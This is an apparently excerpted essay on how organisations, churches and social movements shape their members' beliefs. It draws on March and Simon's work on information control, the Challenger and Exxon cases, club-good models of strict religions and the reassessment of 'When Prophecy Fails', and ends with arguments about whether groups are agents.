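An earlier study of Google's prediction markets by Cowgill, Zitzewitz and Justin Wolfers found that newly hired employees tended to bet on optimistic outcomes, and that the optimism was stronger on days when Google's share price was rising. Having a stake in the company could explain the link with the share price, but so could a good mood. The new employees' optimism is harder to explain as the gradual effect of years of pay, since they had been paid for the least time. They may have joined because they were enthusiastic, or they may just have been inexperienced traders. The bets are also weaker evidence of sincerity than a house purchase, because the prizes were small enough for someone to back a colleague's project out of loyalty.

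A prediction market can work only on questions that events will settle. An engineer who is wrong about a launch date finds out within months, but she will never face a penalty for being wrong about whether her company does more good than harm. The debates give little support to the view that only the penalty for error matters, which would make broad convictions like this bend the most. In the closest thing to a test of the debaters' values, Schwardmann and colleagues let them divide up to 10 euros between a neutral charity and one connected with the motion. The side they had to argue made hardly any difference to how they divided the money before the debate, and a difference of about a quarter of a step on a nine-step scale afterwards.

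## How organisations control what members know and ask

Someone who reasons well and has nothing to gain can still reach a false conclusion from incomplete information. Employees learn most of what they know about their workplace from colleagues, reports and forms. How an organisation passes information around can therefore shape their beliefs even if pay has not biased their judgment.

In *Organizations* (1958), James March and Herbert Simon described two ways an organisation can control what its members know and ask. One is uncertainty absorption, in which people pass on their conclusions without the evidence and doubts behind them. The other is control over the premises of decisions, meaning the facts and goals that people reason from, which lets a manager influence decisions without giving orders.

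### What gets lost on the way up

Suppose an engineer at a power station thinks a worn seal has a 10 per cent chance of failing this year. Her estimate passes through four levels of management before it reaches the board, and each level understates it by a fifth. Her supervisor reports 8 per cent, the next manager 6.4, the next 5.1, and the board hears:

10% × 0.8⁴ ≈ 4.1%

If the board shuts the reactor down for any risk above 5 per cent, the engineer's own figure would have led to a shutdown, but the reactor keeps running. None of the four managers told a big lie, and each may have thought the person below was a little too cautious.

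A board that knew about this habit could divide the figure it receives by 0.41 to recover the original. But it would then read an honest report of 10 per cent as 24 per cent, so an honest manager would cause a false alarm and soon learn to understate the figures like everyone else. *Dysmemic Pressure* (2025) argues more generally that organisations fail because they select against information, since members suffer for telling the truth and comfortable falsehoods persist. It combines existing theories and doesn't test them on new data.

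An organisation can also lose information when everyone reports honestly. Suppose the engineer thinks the seal is probably sound, with a 1 per cent risk of failure, but sees a one-in-five chance that it came from a bad batch, in which case the risk is 46 per cent. Her average estimate is still 10 per cent. If all four managers pass on that figure unchanged, the board won't know that checking the batch number would show whether the risk is 1 per cent or 46 per cent. If her supervisor asks only for the most likely risk, she will truthfully answer 1 per cent.

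Miscommunication adds to the problem. According to *Horizontal or Vertical?* (2026), economists' models of hierarchies have largely treated the links between people as frictionless. In the paper's model, the noise in a message depends on how long people meet and how well they communicate. But random noise should exaggerate a risk about as often as it understates it, so it can't explain reports that consistently become more reassuring as they move up the hierarchy.

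### Choosing the premises

Simon had already analysed the premises of decisions in *Administrative Behavior* (1947). Simonsen explains that Simon distinguished factual premises, such as information about the organisation and its surroundings, from value premises, such as goals and legal limits. Simon's example was a park foreman choosing between jobs like planting, cutting grass and repairing roads. The foreman's factual premises are his budget, work methods and unit costs, and his value premises are standards such as how clean the park should be. If head office sends him a strict standard for the lawns and no information about the state of the roads, he will probably spend his budget on mowing and neglect the roads, even though nobody has ordered him to neglect them.

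Such control works because people have limited time and information, so they tend to take the first acceptable option they find rather than look for the best one. *The short and glorious history of organizational theory* (Perrow, 1973) describes several devices that exploit this. An organisation's vocabulary highlights some kinds of information and screens out others. People also learn what matters from what the organisation rewards. A company that wants its best salespeople to move into engineering might promote some mediocre engineers, so that the salespeople see where careers now lead and choose to move.

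At the power station, an inspection form might only have space to record whether each valve is within its limits. An inspector who notices that three valves are all drifting towards their limits will tick "yes" three times. Her answers are true, and a manager who reads a year of these forms will reasonably conclude that the valves are fine.

The form may keep people calm without anyone having designed it to. Perrow, in a passage that *Theorizing about organizations* (2019) quotes, warned against the tendency "to find reason, cause, and function in all behavior". Perhaps whoever wrote the form only wanted it to fit on one page. There would be more reason to suspect intent if inspectors had asked for a box about trends and managers had refused to add one. Evidence on how much premises matter in practice is also more limited than the theory's fame suggests. Gündüz (2018), in *Effect of Decision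 Premises That Resolve Issues on Workers*, describes the empirical support for March and Simon's assumptions about behaviour in organisations as modest.

### Three facts in three teams

Sometimes nobody has recognised a danger, so there is no warning to weaken. Suppose the maintenance team at the power station has fitted a backup pump with a valve that sticks in the cold. The operations team plans to switch off the main pump for a night in January, and the buildings team will be repairing the heating in the pump hall that week. Each fact is harmless alone, but together they mean the reactor could lose its cooling. If a regulator asked each team whether it knew of any danger, all three could honestly say no.

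When facts circulate less, the number of people who could see the danger falls even faster. Suppose each of the three teams has 100 people, who all know their own team's fact, and each fact also reaches one in ten people elsewhere, at random. The chance that a given employee knows both of the other facts is 0.1², or 1 per cent, so about three of the 300 staff could see the danger. If each fact reaches only one in a hundred people elsewhere, a tenth as many, the expected number who could see the danger falls to a hundredth of what it was, or 0.03, which means there is only about a 3 per cent chance that anyone could see it.

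Managers often have ordinary reasons to divide knowledge this way. Specialists work faster without everyone else's paperwork, and companies, including AI companies, keep projects separate to protect trade secrets. Even so, the staff may end up too confident in the plant's safety.

### The Challenger launch

On 28 January 1986, the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board. Rubber seals called O-rings had failed to stop hot gas escaping from a joint in one of its booster rockets. The sociologist Diane Vaughan began studying the case because she thought it was a typical example of misconduct. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* recounts that she expected to find "amoral, calculating managers". She changed her mind after finding in National Archives records that NASA had a clear procedure for making decisions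 and consistently followed it.

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), Vaughan used the term "normalization of deviance" to describe how NASA came to see damage to the shuttle's O-rings as an acceptable risk. Engineers couldn't observe the O-rings during a flight, so they inspected them afterwards, worked out what had gone wrong and tried to fix it. The design allowed for no damage to the O-rings, so the first damage, in 1981, was a clear departure from it. But the shuttle had come back safely, and once NASA had accepted some damage, it could compare the next case with what earlier flights had survived. As the shuttle kept returning, damage that would have been alarming in 1981 could look familiar by 1985.

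The shuttle's safe returns were weaker evidence of safety than they must have seemed. All 24 flights before Challenger's last had returned. If every launch had carried a 4 per cent risk of disaster, the chance of 24 safe returns in a row would still have been 0.96²⁴, or about 38 per cent. Flights in warm weather also revealed little about how the seals would behave in the cold.

Vaughan also explained why nobody broke the pattern. Schedules and budgets were tight, and SuperSummary quotes her as saying that compromises between cost, schedule and safety seemed normal to "managers and engineers alike". Information was also poorly shared, a problem she called structural secrecy. PSNet's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (2005) says knowledge was scattered among separate parts of the organisation, which tended to keep it to themselves.

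According to Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, 34 people in three places held a teleconference on the evening before Challenger's launch, when the forecast overnight low was 22°F (−5.5°C). Engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that built the boosters, used data from earlier flights to advise against launching below 53°F (12°C). Their managers, under pressure from NASA, overruled them, and Challenger took off at 36°F (2°C). The presidential commission that investigated the disaster found that the officials who made the final decision had received Thiokol's conclusion but didn't know about the dispute behind it, including the company's initial advice not to launch.

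What NASA's managers asked the engineers to prove also mattered. Columbia Magazine explains that the engineers didn't have enough data to persuade the managers that it was unsafe to fly. If the managers had instead asked for proof that it was safe, the same lack of data would have been a reason to wait.

The main objection to Vaughan's account is that it plays down power. The engineers on the call gave a warning, and people with authority over them set it aside. Psych Safety's *The Challenger Launch Decision* notes that the commission and the press had settled on a similar explanation, that managers knowingly overrode the engineers because of schedule and budget pressure. The objection also fits Perrow's general theory, which *Theorizing about organizations* summarises as treating organisations as a means by which some people control what others do and produce.

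I think the objection succeeds against any version of the story in which information simply failed to arrive, but it doesn't show that the managers expected a disaster. Losing a shuttle in front of the whole country would harm NASA far more than a day's delay, so a manager who thought the seals would probably fail had a strong reason to stop the launch. More plausibly, the managers still thought the risk was acceptable, and pressure to launch affected how much evidence they demanded before stopping. Vaughan's account is compatible with this, since she treats production pressure as part of the culture.

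In 2003, foam insulation broke off the shuttle Columbia's fuel tank during launch and damaged the shuttle's left wing, and Columbia broke apart on its return. The investigating board's report echoed Vaughan's findings about Challenger, but the board had brought her in to take part, so its agreement isn't independent confirmation.

### What Exxon's scientists projected

At Exxon, a warning reached the top of the company. *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023) compares 16 projections of global temperature, dating from 1977 to 2003, with the warming that followed. The projections were found in a review of 32 internal documents and 72 peer-reviewed papers. Company scientists had built or run the models behind 12 of them and had taken the other four from outside work.

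Between 63 and 83 per cent of the projections were statistically consistent with what happened, depending on the method of comparison. They predicted an average of 0.20°C of warming per decade, compared with 0.19°C for 18 projections by academic and government scientists. Supran and colleagues also gave each projection a skill score, which compares its error with the error of predicting no warming. If the world warms by 0.20°C per decade, a projection of 0.25°C has a quarter of the error of a projection of zero, so it scores 75 per cent. The company's own models averaged 72 per cent for temperature over time, and the outside projections averaged 69 per cent.

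Exxon's scientists also told managers how uncertain they were. Their projections had an average uncertainty of 21 per cent either way, a range that ruled out people causing no warming. The average for independent academics was 16 per cent. A scientist briefed Exxon's management committee on warming in 1977, and a 1982 briefing with a projection of future warming circulated widely among managers.

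In public, Exxon stressed the uncertainty in climate science far more than its own scientists did. A 1988 internal memo proposed that the company "emphasize the uncertainty in scientific conclusions" about the greenhouse effect. In 1999 its chief executive, Lee Raymond, said that climate projections relied on "completely unproven climate models, or, more often, sheer speculation". His successor, Rex Tillerson, said in 2015 that the models weren't good enough to show how the effects of 600 parts per million of carbon dioxide would differ from those of 450. In 1982, Exxon had projected a difference in warming of 1.3°C.

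Exxon could maintain its public position without its own experts believing it, just as the tobacco companies could with their denials about nicotine. This doesn't show what Exxon's accountants or refinery workers believed, since they may never have seen the projections. Nor does it prove that Raymond or Tillerson lied. They spoke many years after the early briefings and had as much reason as anyone to find the doubts convincing.

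ExxonMobil rejects the accusation. Borenstein and Bussewitz (2023), in *Study*, quote its spokesman, Todd Spitler, who said that the company's understanding had developed along with that of other scientists and that its research had produced more than 150 papers. He accused critics of presenting "well intended, internal policy debates" as a disinformation campaign. In response to an earlier study by Supran and Naomi Oreskes, ExxonMobil said that its statements had been consistent with its understanding of climate science. It also won a 2019 court case in New York over whether it had misled people about climate change (*Exxon accurately predicted global warming from 1970s*).

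Exxon's critics have interests of their own. Oreskes has worked as a paid consultant for a law firm suing the company, and Supran has received a grant from a foundation that has also funded groups involved in such lawsuits. These interests are a good reason to check their work, and other researchers can do so because the documents and temperature records are public.

The company is right that it didn't keep its research secret, since five of the twelve documents containing projections were peer-reviewed papers. But publishing the research doesn't explain why its executives later dismissed climate models in general.

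ExxonMobil also complains that its critics blur the line between Exxon and Mobil, which were separate companies until 1999. Because they were separate, Mobil's advertisements can't show that Exxon contradicted its own scientists. Supran and Oreskes (2020) reply that the merged company inherited responsibility for both. But that doesn't settle whether a company's statements matched its experts' work, and the remarks by Raymond and Tillerson are better evidence on that question.

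### When control fails

Exxon would have found it hard to keep information from its climate scientists. Eleven of the twelve projections from its own models were joint work with academics, who didn't depend on Exxon's managers for their information. Donald Wuebbles, an atmospheric scientist who co-wrote one of the papers that Supran and colleagues assessed, told Borenstein and Bussewitz that the company's knowledge didn't surprise him, because it was what scientists in general knew.

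Doubt may lead people to look outside their organisation for information. *Uncertainty and Technical Communication Patterns*, a study of six research and development groups, found that technical staff who saw the world outside their firm as more uncertain sought more contact with outside sources. However, talking to outsiders could also have made them less certain.

Leaks and official investigations can expose what an organisation knew, but often too late to help. Journalists uncovered Exxon's memos in 2015, 38 years after the briefing to its management committee. The commission on Challenger questioned the managers in public only after the crew had died. A regulator who visits the power station in December could still prevent an accident, but only by asking for the maintenance records, the operating schedule and the building plans together, since asking each team whether it knows of a danger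 wouldn't be enough.

Staff who share what they know can act sooner. One lunchtime conversation between people from the three teams could reveal the problem with the pump. A manager who wanted to prevent that particular conversation would have to know that the three facts were connected, and would then know about the danger too. A general rule against discussing work with other teams would prevent the conversation even if the manager didn't know about the connection, and would also keep the manager from learning of the danger.

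People outside the organisation can help only if they study the same question. A climate scientist at Exxon could check a projection against the work of dozens of university researchers. An engineer worried about the shuttle's O-rings had far fewer people to ask, and most of them worked for NASA or its contractors.

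## How religions and social movements produce and keep belief

A company can employ people who privately disagree with its public statements, as Exxon did with its climate scientists. A church finds this harder, because belief is part of what it offers. The prospect of heaven comforts only people who expect to go there, and a believer gains little from a prayer meeting where everyone else is a sceptic.

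Churches and movements also can't influence people much through pay, and many ask their members for money instead. They may also have nobody in charge who could plan what members believe. The Jehovah's Witnesses have a governing body, and *Collective Intentionality and the Study of Religion* (Rota, 2023) analyses them as a collective agent. But Sunni Islam has no central governing body, and American opponents of abortion belong to many separate groups.

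*Religious Behaviors as Strategies for Organizing Groups of People* argues that groups use anxiety, or create it, by offering an escape to members who do things that help the group. This reverses the common explanation that people fear death and religious practice relieves the fear. On the paper's account, people keep up religious practices because belonging to a group benefits them. That would explain why churches ask members to give money or visit the sick, but many also ask them to do things that seem to help nobody, such as wearing odd clothes or not dancing.

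### Why strict churches can flourish

In *Sacrifice and Stigma* (1992), the economist Laurence Iannaccone models a religion as a club good, something that members produce together and share among themselves. A service is better when others turn up, sing and mean it, so each member benefits from the others' effort and is tempted to leave it to them. A church can't easily reward fervour, because it can't see it, but it can see whether someone drinks alcohol or dresses like people outside the church.

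A simplified version with invented numbers shows how useless rules could help. Suppose everyone has ten free hours a week. A person who spends r of them on church gets:

U = s(10 − r) + vr + gR

Here s is the value of an hour spent outside the church, and v is the value of an hour at church to the person who spends it. R is the average number of hours members spend at church, and each of those hours is worth g to every member. In this example, s is 6 and g is 4. Half the town is committed, with a v of 5, and the rest are half-hearted, with a v of 1.

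1. Without rules, an hour outside is worth more to everyone than an hour at church. Nobody attends, and everyone gets 60. The committed would get 90 each if they all gave their ten hours, but a person who did so alone would get only about 50.
2. Mild rules, such as a ban on dancing, reduce the value of a member's outside hours to 4.5. The committed now prefer church. The half-hearted join too, but only to enjoy what the others provide.
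3. Severe rules, such as clothes that strangers laugh at, reduce the value of outside hours to 1. A half-hearted person who joined would now get only 50, so he stays out. Everyone who remains is committed.

| | Value of an outside hour to members | Committed person gets | Half-hearted person gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | 6 | 60 | 60 |
| Mild rules | 4.5 | 70 | 65 |
| Severe rules | 1 | 90 | 60 (stays out) |

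The rules make committed members put in more time once s falls below v, and they keep half-hearted people out once the rules reduce s by more than g. Neither effect depends on what the rules forbid, so a ban on coffee would work as well as a ban on dancing if people enjoyed both equally.

Aimone, Iannaccone and colleagues tested this logic in a laboratory, without any doctrine or shared identity. Participants divided money between a group fund and a private account, and could choose to join groups whose members earned less on their private money. Free-riders tended to avoid these groups, and those who joined had more reason to pay into the fund. The experiment shows that otherwise pointless costs can improve cooperation, though churches may have strict rules for other reasons.

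Makowsky (2010) points out in *A Theory of Liberal Churches* that the model accounts well for strict sects but less well for groups that ask for moderate sacrifice, as many large churches do. In the example, if a strict church opened in a town with a mild one, the mild church's committed members would move to it and get 90 instead of 70. The mild church would keep only the people who never turn up, and would soon have nothing to offer even them. One likely reason the model fits moderate churches less well is that members of an old church have mostly grown up in it, so no entry requirement ever screened them.

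The model also takes people's commitment as given, and nobody in it changes their mind about God. A strict church collects believers the way the manufacturer in the earlier hiring example collected optimists.

### Communes and their rules

Communes are a good test of the theory, because a commune soon fails if its members leave the work to each other. In *Cooperation and Commune Longevity*, Sosis and Bressler (2003) collected records of what 83 nineteenth-century American communes required of their members. Typical demands were to give up alcohol or meat, wear plain clothes, stay celibate or avoid outsiders. Religious communes that demanded more lasted longer. In an earlier study of 200 communes, Sosis found that 39 per cent of the religious ones were still running after twenty years, compared with 6 per cent of the secular ones.

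Among secular communes, however, those with stricter demands did not last longer. This is hard to explain with the club model, since a ban on meat should deter the half-hearted whether the reason for it is religion or health. Sosis and Bressler suggested that people resent a demanding rule less when they think it is sacred. If so, both belief and screening helped the religious communes survive.

The records could also be explained in other ways. A commune that lasts fifty years has more time to adopt rules than one that fails after two, and it leaves more documents for historians to find. Bader, Mencken and Parker, in *Where Have All the Communes Gone*, followed 454 modern communes from 1995 and found that religion had no significant direct effect on survival. A commune's size, its age and whether it owned its land did matter. This doesn't refute Sosis and Bressler, who were mainly interested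 in how much a commune demanded of its members. Religion could also help a commune to attract members or buy land, and an analysis that holds size and land ownership constant would miss that benefit.

### Deeds that persuade

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich proposes that practices that demand sacrifice could create new believers by showing that existing believers are sincere. People learn most of what they know from others, who may be lying. One defence is to watch whether speakers do things they would have strong reason to avoid if they didn't believe their own words. Someone who says that a blue mushroom is safe becomes more convincing after eating one. Henrich calls such acts credibility-enhancing displays. A child who sees her parents fast, give away money and lose friends over their faith has good evidence that they mean what they say about God. She may mistake this evidence of their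 sincerity for evidence that their beliefs are true.

*Stability of Groups with Costly Beliefs and Practices* (Wildman and Sosis, 2011) describes a mathematical model by Henrich in which a population can be stable when everyone performs costly displays or when nobody does. When everyone performs them, the young see convincing evidence and grow up to perform them too. A church that relaxes its demands to keep current members might therefore find that their children don't believe.

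Jonathan Lanman and Michael Buhrmester (2017) found some support for this in surveys of Americans. People who remembered their parents acting on their faith were more likely to believe in God, even after allowing for how much the parents had talked about religion. But believers may simply remember their parents as more devout.

### Doctrines without a planner

Groups whose practices happen to produce belief and cooperation well could outlast other groups, as Alchian argued of firms. The biologist David Sloan Wilson applied this idea to religion in *Darwin's Cathedral* (2002), arguing that religious groups can evolve much as organisms do, with doctrines and rituals that bind their members into a unit. One of his cases is Geneva under John Calvin, where a catechism and strict church discipline helped unite a city split into factions. Selection might explain why Calvin's rules spread to other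 countries while most reformers' rules did not, even though he designed them deliberately.

A small advantage can make a religion large if the advantage lasts. The sociologist Rodney Stark, on whose work Wilson drew, estimated that there were about 1,000 Christians in the year 40 and nearly 34 million in 350. Both totals are educated guesses, but an increase of that size needs growth of only 40 per cent a decade, or 3.4 per cent a year.

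Groups of contributors can outcompete other groups even though shirkers do better than contributors within every group, which is the standard objection to group selection. An invented example shows when this can happen. Two congregations have 100 members each, with 80 contributors in the first and 20 in the second. Each member leaves one successor (a child or a convert), plus 0.01 for each contributor in the congregation. Members who contribute leave 0.2 fewer successors than they otherwise would.

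After one generation, the share of contributors has fallen from 80 to 78 per cent in the first congregation and from 20 to 17 per cent in the second. But the share across both congregations combined has risen from 50 to 53 per cent, because the first has grown to 164 members and the second to only 116. If nothing else changed, shirkers would eventually take over the first congregation too. To prevent this, the congregation has to expel shirkers, keep them out with demanding rules or find another way to discourage shirking.

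Ara Norenzayan, Henrich and their co-authors (2016) argued that belief in a god who watches people and punishes wrongdoing helps strangers cooperate, because believers feel watched even where no neighbour can see them. On their account, this cooperation helped societies with powerful, moralising gods grow larger, and others joined them, copied them or lost wars to them. Benjamin Purzycki and colleagues tested part of this in 2016 with 591 people in eight communities, from Siberia to Vanuatu. Participants divided coins in private, and those who thought their god knew more and punished more gave more to distant strangers of the same religion. This is only a correlation, though, and doesn't show whether the belief or the cooperation came first in history.

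Historical data have not settled whether moralising gods appeared before or after large, complex societies. In 2019 Harvey Whitehouse and colleagues analysed 414 past societies and concluded that the gods appeared only afterwards. Bret Beheim and colleagues then showed that the analysis had counted missing records as evidence that a society had no such god. About 60 per cent of the entries on moralising gods were missing, and the conclusion depended on how one treated them. Whitehouse's team retracted the paper in 2021 and later published a new analysis that reached much the same conclusion. The order is still hard to establish because societies without writing left few traces of what they thought their gods would punish.

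Richard Dawkins offered a rival view in *The Selfish Gene* (1976), arguing that the spread of a doctrine may benefit only the doctrine itself. He coined the word "meme" for an idea or practice that passes from person to person by imitation. A meme can have features that help it spread whether or not they help anyone. The threat of hell gets people's attention and gives believers a reason to warn others. A celibate priest has no descendants but has more time to preach, so the doctrine can still spread.

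The two views differ most clearly over how beliefs spread. A belief that passes mainly from parents to children can spread only if the families who hold it do reasonably well, but one that spreads between strangers can harm each person who holds it, as long as they pass it on first. Wilson's view should therefore fit inherited religions best, and Dawkins's should fit fads and chain letters. Many cases fit both views. The Shakers, a celibate American sect, grew to several thousand members by recruiting adults and raising orphans, then dwindled to a handful when recruits stopped coming. Celibacy may have held the group together for decades before it contributed to this decline.

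The anthropologist Dan Sperber objected that people rarely copy ideas faithfully. They rebuild them from fragments, so two Catholics may give quite different accounts of the Trinity after hearing the same sermons. This is a problem for Dawkins, whose theory requires memes to survive copying, and for Wilson, because groups can't pass on a useful doctrine if it changes with every listener. Written creeds and repeated rituals reduce the problem for both theories.

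Wilson's view supports the origin claim by explaining how a group could come to hold a belief because it is useful to the group, without anyone planning it. If Dawkins is right, the group may hold the belief because it spreads easily from person to person, and any benefit to the church is accidental.

### A lottery and a randomised sermon

Two studies have used random selection to test whether religious activity changes what people believe. Pakistan's government allocates its places on the Hajj, the pilgrimage to Mecca, by lottery because more people apply than it can send. David Clingingsmith, Asim Ijaz Khwaja and Michael Kremer (2009) surveyed 1,605 people who had applied to go in 2006 and compared lottery winners with losers.

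The pilgrimage made people more orthodox. Pilgrims prayed in the mosque more often, were roughly twice as likely to fast outside Ramadan, and relied less on local customs such as wearing amulets. They also became more tolerant. They were about 22 per cent more likely to say that people of different religions are equal, and they were more supportive of girls' education and of women working.

The pilgrims moved from local customs to practices that Muslims share worldwide, as one would expect from a ritual that binds a religion together, and no central organisation had to instruct them. They also became more tolerant of other religions, which is harder to explain that way because a group doesn't obviously gain from it. The economists thought that meeting Muslims from many countries was a more likely cause than anything the pilgrims were taught. Everyone in the study had wanted to go on the pilgrimage,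 so the results may not apply to people with little interest in religion.

Gharad Bryan, James Choi and Dean Karlan (2021) studied deliberate persuasion by an evangelical charity in the Philippines. The charity ran weekly classes for very poor households, and the economists randomly chose which communities would get lessons in Protestant theology and values. The study covered more than 6,000 households in 320 communities. Six months after the classes ended, people who had been offered the lessons were more religious by about a tenth of a standard deviation, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to the 54th. Their household income was also about 9 per cent higher, though they didn't report being more satisfied with life.

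Two years later, people in the communities with lessons were no longer more religious than people in the other communities, but they were still more likely to call themselves Protestant and less likely to call themselves Catholic. Fifteen weeks of teaching had evidently produced some belief, which faded when the teaching stopped. The figures are averages over everyone the charity invited, including people who rarely came, so the effect on regular attenders was probably larger.

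### Joining first, believing later

People sometimes join a movement before they agree with it. For *The Making of Pro-life Activists* (2008), the sociologist Ziad Munson interviewed more than 80 activists in four American cities. Nearly half of them had not held clear pro-life views when they first took part, and about a quarter had leaned towards the other side. Typically, someone who had just moved house, married or started college met an activist and went along to a meeting or protest, often to please a friend. Firm beliefs came later, as they took part and heard the arguments. Munson also interviewed people who had never been active, and many of them opposed abortion too, so agreeing with the movement was not enough to make someone join.

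Selection still plays a part. Munson could interview only people who had stayed, so he couldn't measure how often taking part fails to persuade. Someone who went to one protest and left unconvinced would not be among his activists. Activists also like to tell how they once thought differently, and may exaggerate their old doubts. Both problems would make participation seem to change more minds than it does, but they would have to be very large to account for nearly half the activists.

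People also gain from sharing their new companions' views, even if the views are poor. *Simulating the Emergence of New Religious Movements* (Upal, 2005) models 100 agents that repeatedly guess a number and score points for coming close to the average guess. The most successful agents become founders and offer a guessing rule to the rest. In one version, founders offer the worst rule they have. Once ten agents adopt it, their scores depend on their own group's average instead, so the bad rule becomes a good one. In a typical run of this version, every agent had joined a group by the end.

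Upal built that change of scoring into the program, so the result illustrates the idea more than it tests it. The idea fits beliefs that the group itself can make true, such as the belief that members can rely only on each other. The group can't make a flood come on a certain date, so a belief that one will come is also tested by what happens that day.

### The flood that never came

In 1954 Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago, announced that aliens had warned her of a flood that would devastate North America on 21 December, and that flying saucers would rescue her followers before it came. The psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter joined the group with several paid observers, all posing as believers. The psychologists expected committed members who had each other's support to keep their faith when the flood failed to arrive, and to recruit harder to reassure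 themselves.

Their book, *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), reported that this happened. After hours of waiting for the saucers, Martin received a message that the group had spread so much light that the flood had been cancelled. Members who had been turning journalists away then phoned the newspapers. The book became a classic, and scholars have used it to explain the rise of Christianity after the crucifixion.

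Kelly (2025), in *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"*, disputes almost all of this, using Festinger's newly opened papers and UFO magazines of the time. The group had been recruiting for months. Martin had told followers as early as April that the aliens wanted her to spread the news, and in August her follower Charles Laughead, a doctor, wrote to more than fifty editors and publishers. *When Prophecy Fails* claims that none of them printed the letter, but a magazine did so in September. Some of Kelly's other examples are weaker than this evidence from spring and summer, because they date from 18 and 19 December, after the saucers had already failed to appear once.

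The psychologists also influenced the group they were studying. Martin's group treated Riecken as a spiritual authority, "Brother Henry", and he encouraged them. On the night itself, he mocked Martin's first attempt to explain the failure and walked out. Laughead followed him, and Riecken asked for help with his doubts. Laughead replied that he had given up nearly everything and "can't afford to doubt". Riecken then went back in and declared that his doubts were gone, and Martin began writing the message that the flood had been called off. Another observer faked messages from aliens. According to The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off*, the researchers and their observers made up a third of the group.

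Laughead almost stated the theory in his reply, though he had never heard of it. But he was comforting someone he thought was a wavering friend, and what people say when they are doing that is poor evidence of what they would have believed if left alone.

Belief in the prophecy lasted for some days, but the group soon broke up. In 1955 Martin told a UFO magazine that she hadn't really expected a saucer to pick her up bodily, and Laughead suggested that perhaps their spirits had been lifted. Martin went on to teach for decades under another name, but Kelly found no defence of the prophecy in 24 volumes of her later teachings. He concludes that the psychologists misled their readers on purpose, and their notes show that they knew about the earlier recruiting.

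The historian Aaron Gulyas told The Debrief that Kelly pays too little attention to what survived. Martin and the Laugheads became more committed to their belief in aliens even though the flood prophecy failed. Kelly answers that only belief in the prophecy and in the excuse for its failure should count, since the three had already believed in aliens, as had many people outside the group. *The Truth of Messages from Beyond* (2026) gives a reason why the wider belief was so hard to shake, arguing that events can disprove a particular reading of a prophecy but not the prophecy itself. Laughead's remark about spirits shows how easily a believer can find another reading.

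Both sides can therefore be right about what happened. Members gave up the specific prediction within weeks but kept a general outlook that nothing could refute. The case no longer supports the claim that a failed prophecy makes a group recruit harder. It also doesn't show that an organisation sustained its members' belief, because the belief in aliens outlasted the organisation.

Cognitive dissonance theory never rested on this case alone, but the evidence from one of its standard experiments is now in doubt as well. David Vaidis and colleagues (2024) had 39 laboratories ask students to write essays against their own views. The theory predicts that students who feel free to refuse will change their minds more, since they can't blame anyone else for what they wrote. The laboratories found no such difference. Writing the essay moved students towards the position they had argued for in either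 case, much as preparing a case moved the debaters described earlier.

Later studies of other groups mostly agree with Kelly. Researchers who followed a Pentecostal group after a failed apocalypse found no surge in recruiting, and two studies of the Jehovah's Witnesses found that failed predictions reduced recruiting. In *Failed Prophecies Are Fatal*, Kelly (2025) reviews the published cases and finds that the most common outcome is that the group ends. These cases may understate how often groups end, because scholars are more likely to study groups that survived. Groups that based their predictions on the Bible did better than those that relied on a leader's private revelations. The Jehovah's Witnesses have outlived several failed dates and now have more than eight million members, who can blame a failed date on a misreading of the Bible and still trust the Bible itself. Martin's followers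 had only her messages to go back to, and her two most important followers had met her that same year.

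## Whether treating an organisation as an agent explains more than the alternatives

Hiring, pay, reporting habits and ritual can all bring members' beliefs into line with what suits an organisation. Sociologists and economists have explained each of these mostly through the choices of individuals. Saying that a company or a church wants its members to believe something therefore adds to these explanations only if it explains or predicts something that facts about individuals don't.

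### The indispensability argument

Group-agent realism is the view that some organised groups really are agents, over and above their members. List argues for it from two premises:

1. We can't make sense of what certain organised groups do without ascribing goals and beliefs to them.
2. If we can't explain a thing's behaviour without ascribing a property to it, we have a provisional reason to think that it really has that property.

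It follows that we have a provisional reason to think these groups really are agents.

List supports premise 2 by comparison with physics. Physicists can't explain certain phenomena without gravity and electromagnetic fields, which is a good reason to believe in both. That reason is provisional, because a later theory might explain the same phenomena without them.

Premise 1 is a claim about social science. Economists model firms as rational actors, and scholars of international relations modelled the Cold War as a two-player game between the United States and the Soviet Union. List suggests that a profit-maximising firm fits economists' model of a self-interested rational agent better than any human does.

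Not all economists take such models literally. Milton Friedman argued in 1953 that a theory can predict well by treating things as if they had goals. The leaves on a tree grow roughly where they would if each one sought as much sunlight as possible, but nobody concludes that leaves want sunlight. List could answer that botanists can explain the leaves by how plants grow, so they don't need to ascribe goals to them. That answer is fair, but the argument then depends on premise 1. It fails if another account explains what firms do equally well and ascribes goals only to people.

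### What a crowd lacks

Philip Pettit's first test for a group agent is what he calls purposive flexibility. An agent must adapt what it does to keep pursuing its goals as circumstances change. In *Five elements of group agency*, a sunflower that turns to follow the sun fails this test because it copes with only one kind of change. A simple robot that stands fallen bottles upright passes because it can deal with bottles of various sizes in various places.

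Pettit's example of a group that does not qualify as an agent is people on a beach who form a human chain to reach a drowning child. They share a goal and carry out a plan together. But nothing about how the group is organised determines what it would have done if there had been a life raft, or if the same people had been out hiking and the child had been stuck on a crumbling cliff. We could only guess what such helpful individuals might think of. A company or a church has procedures for working out what to do in new situations, which Pettit describes as a plan for making plans, so it can have a definite disposition to act in a situation it has never faced.

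Ant colonies and beehives are flexible too, but Pettit thinks human groups differ because people have to go along with a group knowingly, while an ant does its part more or less mechanically. He explicitly assumes that no hidden mechanism forms people into a group agent without their knowledge. This limits what his account can explain about belief, because self-selection and motivated belief often work unnoticed. A group could therefore pass all of Pettit's tests and still play no part in why its members agree.

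The group also needs a recognised way of settling what it thinks. The simplest is to let one person decide everything, but Pettit points out that the only agent might then be that person, with the others carrying out his or her wishes. The small Brazilian firms described earlier may be cases of this.

Townsend (2013), in *Being and Becoming in the Theory of Group Agency*, raises a puzzle about how any group could begin to meet these conditions. In Pettit's theory, people become a group agent by undertaking to reason together. But it seems that only an agent can undertake something, and the group isn't one yet. The obvious solution is that the individuals undertake it jointly, much as the rescuers formed their chain. List allows for this, since he says that joint action can be an ingredient of group agency. An opponent will then ask why individuals who can found a company together without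 a group mind should need one to run it.

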